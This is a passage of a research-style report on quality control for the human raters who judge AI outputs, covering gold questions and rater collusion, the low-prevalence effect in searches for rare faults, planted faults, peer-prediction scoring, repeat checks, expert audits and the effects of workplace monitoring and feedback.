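Checco and colleagues showed that raters could work together to recognise gold questions, even when the questions look exactly like ordinary tasks. This is possible because a typical platform shows each ordinary task to only a few raters but reuses a small pool of gold questions across many. In one of their examples, a job has 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary tasks, each answered by three raters. After 50 raters have taken the opening quiz of ten gold questions, the average gold question has already appeared five times. In this simplified model, raters who pooled what they had seen could then recognise a gold question more than 99.9% of the time.

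Checco and colleagues tested the effect of this by replaying the records of two real, completed jobs in which workers had classified sentences by political topic. They assumed that all workers shared what they saw, answered likely gold questions carefully and ignored the rest.

| | First job | Second job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 336 | 230 |
| Judgments | 29,594 | 76,183 |
| Share of questions that were gold | 12.4%, or 4.4% in some simulations | 4.3% |
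| Time needed once the attack worked | as little as a fifth of normal | about half of normal |

In both jobs, workers' average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the required 70%, so the platform would have noticed no problem while collecting worthless answers to most of the ordinary tasks.

This is a worst case, because not everyone would join in. If half the workers took part, the attack would be at most as effective by the end of the job as one involving all the workers would be halfway through. Workers may also behave better than the simulation assumed. Checco, Bates and Demartini gave workers the warnings in a follow-up study, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. The workers spent more time on the likely gold questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of the work went up. Perhaps they mainly wanted to avoid an unfair rejection, though people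 who seek out such a tool may have other aims.

The obvious defence, a larger pool of gold questions, is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add about 54% to the cost of a job. Asking more people to answer each ordinary task helps little. A platform can also stop choosing gold questions purely at random, or generate new ones different enough from each other that workers cannot match them. Penalising fast work would make the attack harder, but it would also punish quick, honest raters.

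Checco and colleagues think keeping workers for longer is the most promising approach. When a few people do most of a job, fewer newcomers take the opening quiz and each gold question appears less often. Workers also tend to get better at the task with experience. These benefits are a reason not to combine gold questions with heavy tracking, since closer monitoring made new hires at the Chinese car maker more likely to quit.

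Another option is "visible gold", in which raters get feedback on their answers to test questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tried this on tasks in which the amount of work varies, such as marking every object in a picture, where a lazy worker can mark fewer. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality significantly higher than doing only one of these, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. The best design adjusted the testing over time and had several levels of consequences. Reviewing a long answer is similar, because nobody knows in advance how many faults it contains.

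### Why reviewers miss rare faults

A reviewer may read hundreds of good outputs for each one with a serious fault. Psychologists who study searches for tumours and weapons have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, published in October 2025.

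Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set with many cancers. The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-security game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

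People may miss a rare target because they have become worse at telling it from harmless things, or because they demand more evidence before reporting it. Suppose how faulty an output seems to a reviewer follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another for faulty ones, with averages two standard deviations apart. A reviewer who reports anything above the midpoint finds 84% of the faults and wrongly flags 16% of the sound outputs. If the reviewer raises this threshold by half a standard deviation, those figures fall to 69% and 7%, even though the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as before.

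Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that the rarity of targets mainly shifts people's threshold for reporting them, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). People's ability to tell targets from other things changed by only 0.13, with an interval that includes zero. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

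Some of the misses may have other causes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. An undo button would easily fix those, but Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that neither the chance to correct a response nor a forced wait before answering removed the effect in harder searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from June 2026, proposes that people who rarely see a target stop paying attention. Haste and inattention are both plausible in someone who has approved 200 answers in a row.

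AI companies should expect this problem to grow. As models improve, serious faults become rarer, so reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports use a form of gold question to deal with the same problem. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the security officer reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the purpose is to make threats appear more often and to give officers feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Airports also record the share of fake threats each officer finds. At many airports, an officer who finds too few has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

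Officers find about 80 to 90% of the fake threats. This may overstate how many real ones they would find, because some of the fakes look wrong, and an officer who learns to spot bad editing can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to judge 600 of these images. The officers rated 34% as either visibly artificial, for example because a knife passed through the heel of a shoe, or unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. They rated 65% of the images of loose items in a tray this way, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

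Some evidence suggests that the system improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports that had adopted the system found more threats than airports that had not. The airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't check much of this because the system's performance data are classified. Most public evidence about the mechanism comes from laboratories.

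### More hits, and sometimes more false alarms

Wolfe's team tried several remedies for the prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was interrupting a long search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. According to Chen and Howe, people looked at 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, interspersed with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. They then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had simply lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Two later studies, one with laboratory specialists who screen for cervical cancer and one with baggage screeners, found that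 bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from harmless things.

Planting targets takes time that a company could use for a second reviewer, and Chen and Howe compared the two approaches. In one condition, two people checked every image for a target that appeared 4% of the time. In the other, one person checked each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a target, which raised the overall rate to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra images beforehand. With shapes that imitated tumours, planting targets led to more hits and more false alarms than a second reviewer did, and participants told tumours from harmless shapes about equally well under both approaches. The study was small, with seven pairs of initial observers in each experiment.

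Becker and colleagues got a better result with a simpler task, in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers mixed 50 extra images containing a T into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary images. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less. The results probably differ because a T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it, whereas a blurred disc might or might not be a tumour. A doubtful claim in a chatbot's answer is usually more like the disc.

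Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how rare and how serious the faults are. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and planted faults lower the reviewer's threshold by half a standard deviation, back to the midpoint in the earlier example. The reviewer finds 1.5 more faults on average but wrongly flags 91 more sound outputs, or about 60 false alarms for each extra fault found. If an expert needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra fault found takes about five hours of expert time. That time is well spent if the fault is an instruction that could poison a patient, but not if it is a misplaced comma.

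### People find what the company plants

Becker and colleagues found a more serious limitation when they asked 160 people to look for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. The benefit for each letter grew with its share of the planted targets.

An experiment with eye tracking suggests why. In images without a target, people did not examine significantly more items when the block included planted targets (16.8 on average, compared with 16.5). But in those blocks, they looked first at letters that resembled the target planted most often. So planted targets seem to affect where people look first more than how thoroughly they search.

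If reviewers of AI answers met only planted errors in dates and names, they would probably become good at checking those but might still overlook a false medical claim or a program that deletes the wrong file. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one category, such as several kinds of weapon, might help people find other members of the category, but this still needs testing. Wolfe's experiment with bursts supports the idea a little, because people later had to find different knives and guns from the ones in the bursts.

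### Does feedback matter?

Planted targets work even without feedback, according to another of Becker and colleagues' experiments. They planted one letter in 80% of the extra images and the other in 20%, and told only about half of the 81 participants whether they had been right. Across both groups, the share of ordinary targets that people found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. People without feedback improved only at finding the letter that was planted often, while those with feedback also got somewhat better at finding the other one. Feedback shows people the targets they missed; without it, targets seem even rarer than they are.

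This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, in which feedback after every image made the prevalence effect larger. The results differ because people who hear after every ordinary image that there was nothing to find learn how rare targets are and raise their threshold for reporting one, while feedback only on planted targets makes targets seem more common. A company that reviews AI outputs can rarely give immediate feedback on ordinary ones anyway, because nobody knows yet whether they contain a fault.

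*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also found that false feedback helps. In earlier studies of this kind, researchers told people they had missed targets that were never there. A rating company should not copy this, because its reviewers can lose pay or work over a missed fault and would have good reason to feel cheated.

### Planting faults in AI outputs

None of these visual experiments involved reading. A security officer looks over a bag in seconds, while a reviewer may spend an hour reasoning about what a program does. But the two mechanisms that seem to matter, expecting faults to be rare and habitually looking for familiar ones, do not obviously depend on pictures.

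A company that tries this would do best to copy faults that earlier reviewers or users found in real outputs, and to plant many types, including rare ones. Reviewers should not be able to tell that an output has been edited. A sentence inserted into an answer may differ in style from the text around it, just as a gun badly inserted into an X-ray image can be recognized as fake. The company also needs to record what it planted and remove it before the outputs go anywhere else.

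Planted faults do not measure false alarms, so a company that pays reviewers only for the faults they find would reward those who flag everything. The company can't easily test for false alarms by planting outputs with no faults, because hardly anyone can certify that a long program has none. But it can ask reviewers to explain each fault they report and have an expert check a sample of the explanations, which is usually quicker than reviewing the whole output again.

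A reviewer's score on planted faults is also imprecise. If someone finds 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 58% to 92%. With ten reviewers and 200 planted faults, the team's average is much more precise, so planted faults are better for judging a review process than for ranking individuals.

The team's score also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults it missed. If reviewers find 80% of the planted faults and eight real ones, there were probably about ten real faults, and two remain. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If the real ones are harder and reviewers find only half of them, there were 16, and the company would release a product with eight faults while expecting two.

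## How can raters be scored when no correct answer is known?

A company can score raters on faults it planted itself, but for most of the material they judge, nobody has worked out the right answer, and sometimes there may not be one. The company can still compare a rater's answer with other raters' answers, the same rater's earlier answer, or a senior reviewer's opinion, but any of these comparisons can count against a rater who is right.

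### Paying raters who agree

The simplest scheme pays two raters when their answers match. In 2004, Von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same label. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check, and describes such schemes as disguised guessing games. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

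Paying raters for agreeing with each other can also discourage them from reporting subtle errors in AI answers. Suppose only 30% of careful raters notice an error, and each rater earns $1 for matching a random peer. A rater who reports the error earns 30 cents on average, while one who misses it earns 70 cents and spends less time. A rater who finds the error but suspects that others haven't can therefore earn more by keeping quiet. Raters who approve everything without reading it match each other every time and earn the full $1.

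Adding raters makes the majority less likely to notice this error. The majority of three raters notices it 22% of the time, and the majority of nine only 10%.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's, and is meant to make honest answers pay best. The first version, from 2005, required the company to know in advance how likely people were to hold each opinion, and people could earn at least as much by all giving the same answer as by answering honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh largely solved both problems in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) by comparing people's answers across several tasks.

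Their scheme is for questions with two possible answers, such as whether an output is good or bad. The platform picks a peer who did the same task and awards the rater one point if the two agree. It then looks at other tasks, which only one of them did, and works out how often each of them answers "good". From the point it subtracts the agreement that these habits would produce by chance. If the rater calls a share x of their other tasks good, and the peer a share y, then

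score = agreement on the shared task (1 or 0) − [x·y + (1 − x)·(1 − y)]

Suppose both raters always answer "good". They earn a point for agreeing, but x and y are both 1, so the platform subtracts a point and they earn nothing. A rater who does this alone gains nothing on average either. If the peer calls 60% of outputs good, the lazy rater agrees 60% of the time, and the platform subtracts 0.6. Answering at random also earns nothing on average, whatever the mix of answers.

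Careful raters agree more often than their habits predict because they are reacting to the same output. Suppose half of all outputs are good and each rater is right 90% of the time. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so 82% of the time. The platform subtracts 0.5, which leaves an average score of 0.32. In general, if both are right with probability p and a share g of outputs is good, the average score is

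2·(2p − 1)²·g·(1 − g)

(Dasgupta and Ghosh leave out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect their argument.) The score shrinks as one answer becomes rarer. If 99% of outputs are good, the score is only about 0.013, so a platform would have to pay 25 times as much per point to give careful reviewers the same reward.

### What the scheme assumes

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, each rater does best to do the same. They also prove that raters earn no more in any other equilibrium, meaning a situation where nobody gains by changing only their own behavior. The proofs assume that every task has a true answer, that careful raters find it more than half the time, and that raters who make no effort can only guess. They also assume that raters don't know who their peers are and can't tell before starting which tasks deserve effort.

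Even so, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone else answers at random, a rater who works hard earns nothing for it, because those answers don't depend on the outputs. If everyone swaps "good" and "bad", they earn as much as honest raters, though that is unlikely in practice.

A few trusted raters can remove the equilibrium in which everyone guesses. As long as each rater has some chance of being paired with a trusted one, careful work earns more on average than guessing, and the platform doesn't need to know which raters are trustworthy. But the payments might have to be very large. If everyone else is guessing and the chance of a trusted peer is 1%, careful work raises a rater's average score in the example by only 0.0032. If clicking through saves $2.50 worth of time, each point would have to be worth about $780 to make careful work worthwhile.

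The weakest assumption is that lazy raters can only guess. Suppose raters who compare two answers all pick the longer one. They always agree, and since the longer answer comes first about half the time, the platform subtracts only 0.5. Each rater then earns 0.5, more than the 0.32 careful raters earn. Raters who all asked the same chatbot would do just as well. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the scheme to questions with more than two answers, but its method for two answers is the same, so this weakness remains.

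### Experiments with people

Few researchers have tested peer prediction on people. In the first experiment, by Gao and colleagues in 2014, MTurk workers repeatedly received a private signal and were asked to report it. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on fixed pay told the truth more often, a result that *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) also describes. Lehmann points out that the game was easy to manipulate and that honesty took no effort, because workers only had to repeat what they had seen. Raters, however, have to work to find the honest answer.

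Baillon, Peker and van der Zee included that effort in a more recent experiment, which Lehmann describes. People had to say which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. They could answer immediately, or first do unpaid tasks, each of which let them draw a marble from the true box. People paid for the right answer did the most unpaid tasks, those paid through bets on their peers' answers did fewer, and those on fixed pay did the fewest. People who did more tasks answered more accurately.

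Two other studies tried a related scheme, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers answering questions about themselves. Both found small improvements in data quality. Many apparent successes don't really test peer prediction, because researchers told people that honesty would earn them the most without explaining the formula. People became more honest, but they might have done so whatever the formula was. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these schemes yet, mainly because few people understand how their answers affect their pay.

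### Asking the same rater twice

*How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, proposes a check that needs no other raters. In its model, η is the chance that a rater treats a comparison carefully, and the rest of the time the rater flips a coin. The company can estimate η by having an expert label some of the same comparisons, or by giving the rater some comparisons twice. The expected rates of agreement are

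with an expert: (1 + c·η) / 2

with the rater's own earlier answer: (1 + (1 − δ)·η) / 2

Here c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert favor the same answers. It is near 1 if nearly everyone prefers the same answer and near 0 if most comparisons are close calls. Careful raters change their minds on a share δ/2 of repeated comparisons.

The table applies these formulas to a rater who is careful 80% of the time and one who is always careful. The last column estimates how many comparisons a company needs to tell them apart, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

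| Check | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Agreement if always careful | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert, if careful people choose the same answer 75% of the time | 60.0% | 62.5% | about 4,100 |
| Expert, if careful people choose the same answer 95% of the time | 82.4% | 90.5% | about 190 |
| Repeats, if a careful rater changes 1% of answers | 89.2% | 99.0% | about 60 |
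| Repeats, if a careful rater changes 20% of answers | 74.0% | 80.0% | about 530 |

Liu and colleagues also estimate the fewest expert checks that even an ideal test would need on four real preference datasets. For three of them, the minimum is roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per rater. The fourth needs far fewer because one answer is usually clearly better. If each rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week and the company wants a weekly assessment, experts would have to check a few hundred of each rater's comparisons every week. The company could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but then it would need a way to assess the experts.

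A more informative check makes both a pass-or-fail bonus and steadily rising pay work better, and it helps steadily rising pay more. Suppose the comparisons are as close as in the table's first row and careful raters change only 1% of their answers. For a rater who is careful 90% of the time, one repeat is then as informative as about 66 expert checks.

That advantage depends on careful raters rarely changing their answers, and people are probably most likely to change their minds on close calls. If they change 20% of their answers, repeats are still better than expert checks on close calls but worse than expert checks on clear comparisons.

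A bigger problem is that a rater can be consistently wrong. Someone who always picks the longer answer never contradicts themselves, so they score higher than a careful rater who occasionally has second thoughts. Someone who misreads an instruction the same way every time, or who remembers their earlier answer, also scores higher. The model leaves these raters out because it assumes that careless raters choose at random. A company that paid for consistency would give these raters the full bonus, while a careful rater who noticed an error only on the second reading would lose money. Swapping the order of the two answers would expose someone who always clicks the first one, but not someone who always picks the longer one.

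*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws attention to changes in a rater's state during the work, as opposed to lasting differences in background or perspective. A rater who is exhausted by evening may give different answers than in the morning, even while trying equally hard. If many raters contradict themselves late in the day, the company should probably change their hours before removing any of them.

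### Audits by senior reviewers

An expert who earns $150 an hour and spends six minutes on a comparison costs $15 per check. The 190 checks in the table would cost $2,850, five times what a rater paid $30 an hour earned for the same comparisons.

Lehmann notes that rewarding accuracy with pay can still work when the company checks only some answers. Paying $10 for each correct judgment on a randomly audited 1% of tasks is worth the same on average as paying ten cents for each correct judgment on every task. But the rater's pay becomes less certain, as it does with bonuses for gold questions.

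Scoring people against experts can encourage them to do good work if they trust the experts. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, also described by Lehmann, 1,284 people on Prolific made forecasts. Some earned more if they correctly predicted what a team of proven forecasters had said. This group was more accurate than people on fixed pay, and not significantly less accurate than people whose pay depended on what happened.

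But in some fields experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts on eight factors, after a 90-minute practice session with the scales. Reliability is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics.

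One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses the same score, two out of five, for how clearly they set out the AI's limits. A platform that looks for careless raters would probably flag this. But the psychiatrist explained in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional, and few responses did. A colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the colleague gave a four, the first psychiatrist gave a two 96% of the time. If either had audited the other, they would have marked almost every score wrong, although both had sensible standards.

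Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. They may be right about the values, but a company can still decide whether it wants the reminder and write its decision into the instructions. The study had only three raters, too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general.

An auditor may also know less than the rater. If the auditor is guessing, c is zero in Liu and colleagues' formula, and every rater agrees with the auditor half the time, however careful they are. If the auditor tends to be wrong, c is negative and careful work lowers the score. Suppose a specialist picks a correct but hesitant answer over a confident wrong one 90% of the time, while a hurried auditor does so 30% of the time. They agree on 34% of such comparisons, while a rater who flips a coin agrees with the auditor on 50%, so the audit ranks the coin-flipper higher.

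Raters can reduce this risk by showing their evidence, such as the input that makes a program fail. An auditor who could never have found that input can still check it by running the program.

### Carelessness or a different opinion?

Suppose 30% of raters find a joke demeaning and the rest find it harmless. An agreement score treats the 30% like raters who noticed a subtle error that most others missed, but here the majority may not have missed anything. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can come from ambiguous material or different values, and that majority votes can under-represent some social groups.

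Some developers therefore try to remove mistakes and keep real disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences in how raters grade two answers, as long as the raters prefer the same one. For example, one rater might grade the answers good and normal while another grades them good and bad.

Removing inconsistent people is riskier because it can change the verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in a particular direction rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many responses are not real preferences,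 because people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. If so, removing these raters could improve the data. But if people with a particular background found the questions more confusing, the filter would remove their views too. The size of the change isn't enough to tell which happened.

Having raters judge the same item twice and explain their answers is more useful than doing either alone. A rater who keeps changing their answer and can't explain it is probably careless or has no settled opinion. A rater who gives the same unpopular answer twice, with a reason that fits the material, probably means it. The company can then use the reason to decide whether the rater noticed an error that others missed or holds a value on which people differ.

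### Who gains by finding what others missed?

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme can reward a rater who notices a subtle error, depending on the question raters are asked. An answer's average score is the share of peers who give it on this task minus the share who give it across all tasks. Suppose raters are asked to flag faulty outputs, 20% of outputs contain an error, 30% of raters notice each error, and nobody flags a sound output. Peers flag 6% of all outputs, so flagging a faulty output scores 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 on average, while approving it scores −0.24. The rater who flags it gains despite being in the minority, because peers flag that output more often than they flag outputs in general.

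The advantage disappears if flags are common. If peers flag 40% of outputs, mostly for trivial faults, reporting the subtle error loses 0.10. It also disappears when raters compare two answers. Raters pick each position about half the time, so a rater who picks the correct answer along with 30% of peers loses 0.20, and one who picks the popular wrong answer gains 0.20. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that careful raters are usually right.

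| Method | Average score for finding the error | Average score for missing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with a random peer | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Peer prediction, flagging faulty outputs | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Peer prediction, comparing two answers | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Repeated task | 1 if found both times, 0 if found only once | 1 |
| Auditor who also misses the error | 0 | 1 |
| Auditor who checks the rater's evidence | 1 | 0 |

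Even when raters are rewarded for finding an error, the reward has to be large enough to make up for the extra time it takes. Rewarding effort may also disadvantage raters who have little time or don't know the task well, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns.

An auditor who checks evidence is expensive, but the company can focus the auditor on outputs that at least one rater has flagged. Suppose three raters each check the same 1,000 outputs, 200 of which contain an error that 30% of raters notice. A majority vote finds about 43 of the errors. If an auditor instead reads the explanation behind every flag, even when the other two raters approved the output, the company finds about 131. This takes about 11 hours at five minutes per output, or longer if there are false alarms. No rater flags the other 69 errors, so the auditor should also check a random sample of the outputs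 that everyone approved.

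## Does it matter what raters are told and how the data are used?

Two platforms can use the same gold questions and audits but treat their raters differently. One explains how it scores raters, shows them their mistakes and lets them appeal, while the other suspends them without giving a reason. In many jobs, workers tend to view monitoring more favorably when employers are open about it, but few studies have tested whether openness also improves their work. Showing people their mistakes can improve their work, depending on what they learn from it.

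### Purpose, openness and control

Ravid and colleagues grouped studies by the reason employers gave for monitoring. The table shows correlations with monitoring from the preliminary 2020 version of their analysis, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Reason given | Attitudes to the job | Task performance | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging performance | −0.20 (9) | 0.08 (11) | 0.15 (10) |
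| Helping people learn | 0.20 (3) | too few studies | no studies |
| Keeping records or safety | 0.05 (3) | 0.20 (10) | 0.16 (4) |
| None | −0.27 (3) | −0.05 (8) | 0.19 (6) |

For attitudes, monitoring without a reason looks worst and monitoring that helps people learn looks best, but each estimate comes from only three studies and has a confidence interval that includes zero. The intervals for task performance overlap too. Siegel and colleagues also compared monitoring with and without a stated reason and found no clear difference. The Upwork experiment by Kala and Lyons is better evidence that explanations matter, because it randomly varied the reason.

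People were more stressed when they were monitored, whatever the purpose of the monitoring. Monitoring meant only to help people learn might be an exception, but no study of it had measured stress.

In other studies, which compared more open monitoring with less open monitoring, openness had a correlation of 0.22 with a sense of fairness (eight studies) and 0.38 with satisfaction (four studies). Its correlation with performance, broadly defined, was 0.10, with an interval that includes zero. Only two studies looked at task performance and two at stress, too few for Ravid and colleagues to analyze. A rating company that explains its monitoring can therefore expect raters to resent it less, but has little reason to assume that their judgments will improve.

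Workers under more invasive monitoring had worse attitudes (−0.17, from 17 studies). They also performed worse in six studies, though most of those measured behavior such as helping colleagues rather than the core work. People who had some control over how or when their employer monitored them thought the monitoring was fairer (0.26, from seven studies). Scale AI's optional screen-recording tool gives raters only limited control of this kind, since those who refuse it lose access to some paid work.

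### Targets and feedback in monitored jobs

Siegel and colleagues examined whether the effects of monitoring change when workers also have a performance target or get feedback from the system. The numbers in brackets are samples.

| Outcome | With feedback | Without feedback | With a target | Without a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | −0.31 (2) | −0.10 (5) | −0.25 (2) | −0.08 (5) |
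| Stress | 0.27 (4) | −0.02 (11) | 0.04 (2) | −0.01 (12) |
| Performance | 0.05 (6) | −0.02 (21) | −0.01 (4) | −0.02 (24) |

A correlation of 0.27 means that the average person who is monitored and gets feedback is more stressed than about 71% of unmonitored people. But feedback may not be the cause, because three of the four samples with feedback came from workplaces, while all 11 without it came from laboratories. Monitoring was correlated with stress in workplaces generally (0.16) but not in laboratories (0.00), perhaps because a student in an experiment has no job to lose.

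There is even less evidence on targets. The figure for satisfaction comes from two samples with only 120 people in total, and the intervals with and without a target overlap. Neither targets nor feedback clearly improved performance.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers may find a monitoring system's feedback unhelpful because it often covers little more than how much work they have done. A rater who sees that they took seven minutes on a five-minute task learns that they were slow, but not whether the extra two minutes improved the judgment.

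### When feedback improves judgment

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), the standard work on feedback, pooled 607 comparisons of people who did and did not get feedback. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, so the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of those without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse.

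Kluger and DeNisi attribute this to where feedback directs attention. Feedback about the task, such as the correct solution, helps people see what to change. Feedback that makes people think about themselves, including praise and threats to their self-esteem, takes attention away from the work. The benefit of feedback also depended on how difficult the task was, averaging about 0.55 standard deviations on simple tasks and close to zero on very complex ones.

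A weekly message that a rater scored 82% and is in danger of removal is mostly about the rater, whereas a note that an answer gave the adult dose of a drug for a child is about the task, and the rater can use it the next time a dose appears. Hard comparisons are closer to the complex tasks, so even good notes may help less with them than with simple labels. In the Kenyan field experiment, feedback similarly improved workers' photos but not their answers about grass.

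In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow and colleagues (2012) asked online workers to review six products they owned. One group got no immediate feedback, another assessed its own reviews, and a third received comments from an expert while working. Self-assessment and expert comments both led to better reviews than no feedback, and both helped people improve over time. People who heard from an expert also revised their work more. Self-assessment is much cheaper, so a platform could reasonably start with a short checklist, although raters using one will still miss errors they don't recognise as errors.

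Corrections can also teach the wrong habit. Le and colleagues (2010) studied workers who judged search results and were told when they got a training question wrong. Accuracy was highest when the correct answers to the training questions were spread evenly across the possible ratings. If most of the training answers are "relevant", workers can learn to expect that answer. For the same reason, a platform that corrects raters only when they miss a fault may teach them to report too many faults.

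Asking raters for reasons can help even if nobody replies. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell and colleagues (2016) collected about 10,000 judgments of web pages from workers on MTurk and asked some of the workers to copy the passage that supported their rating. Those workers' judgments were more reliable, and once they had some practice, the extra step took almost no time. The copied passages also gave auditors something to check.

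In *MicroTalk*, by Drapeau and colleagues (2016), some workers justified their answers to a difficult language task, and others reconsidered theirs after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%. The method suits errors that most raters miss, because one good explanation can change several minds. It could also spread an error, since confident arguments for wrong answers often persuade people, as they persuaded Wen and colleagues' judges.

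None of these experiments tested raters of modern chatbots or lasted as long as a real job. But they suggest that a platform should work on giving raters comments about particular judgments before it builds another dashboard.

### What raters know about the rules

Many raters don't know what their platform expects of them. In the survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36% said the metrics for staying in good standing were very unclear, 50% said somewhat unclear, and only 14% found them completely clear. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, but the sample would have to be very unusual to produce a figure that low if clear metrics were common.

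Unclear metrics often came with unclear instructions. More than 80% of respondents said that at least once a month they got tasks they were not adequately trained for. A worker in Texas said the required accuracy was 97%, measured against documents that did not cover the range of answers raters had to judge. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of all unusable work.

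Instructions can also lower accuracy even when raters understand them. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialist answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows the new rule may approve a well-written medical answer without being able to tell whether the treatment is safe, and tighter monitoring would only show that the rater had followed the instructions.

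### Which parts of a test should stay secret?

Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, since raters who know exactly how a check works can satisfy it without doing the job. Krista Pawloski, who works on MTurk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform justifies saying little about suspensions by citing the need to stop scammers. Pawloski argued that honest workers still deserve to know why they are losing their income.

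The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a platform can disclose how often it uses gold questions and still keep the questions themselves secret. If one task in ten is a gold question with two possible answers, a rater who guesses on every task will fail a gold question once every 20 tasks on average. If guessing saves the rater $2.50 per task, as before, it pays only when each failure costs the rater less than $50. Knowing the frequency doesn't help the rater cheat, because any task could be a gold question.

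Disclosure may even strengthen the deterrent. A rater who thinks that only one task in 100 is a test expects to fail on one task in 200, and will guess unless failing costs at least $500. Telling that rater the real frequency makes guessing less attractive. (If raters overestimate the frequency, the truth has the opposite effect.)

Whether to tell raters the pass mark is a harder question. In Liu and colleagues' model, raters who know it aim only slightly above it, so publishing the exact number may lower effort. But hiding it leaves careful raters unsure whether they are about to lose their jobs. A platform could keep the exact pass mark private but publish what it counts as a good judgment and warn raters well before their scores fall too low.

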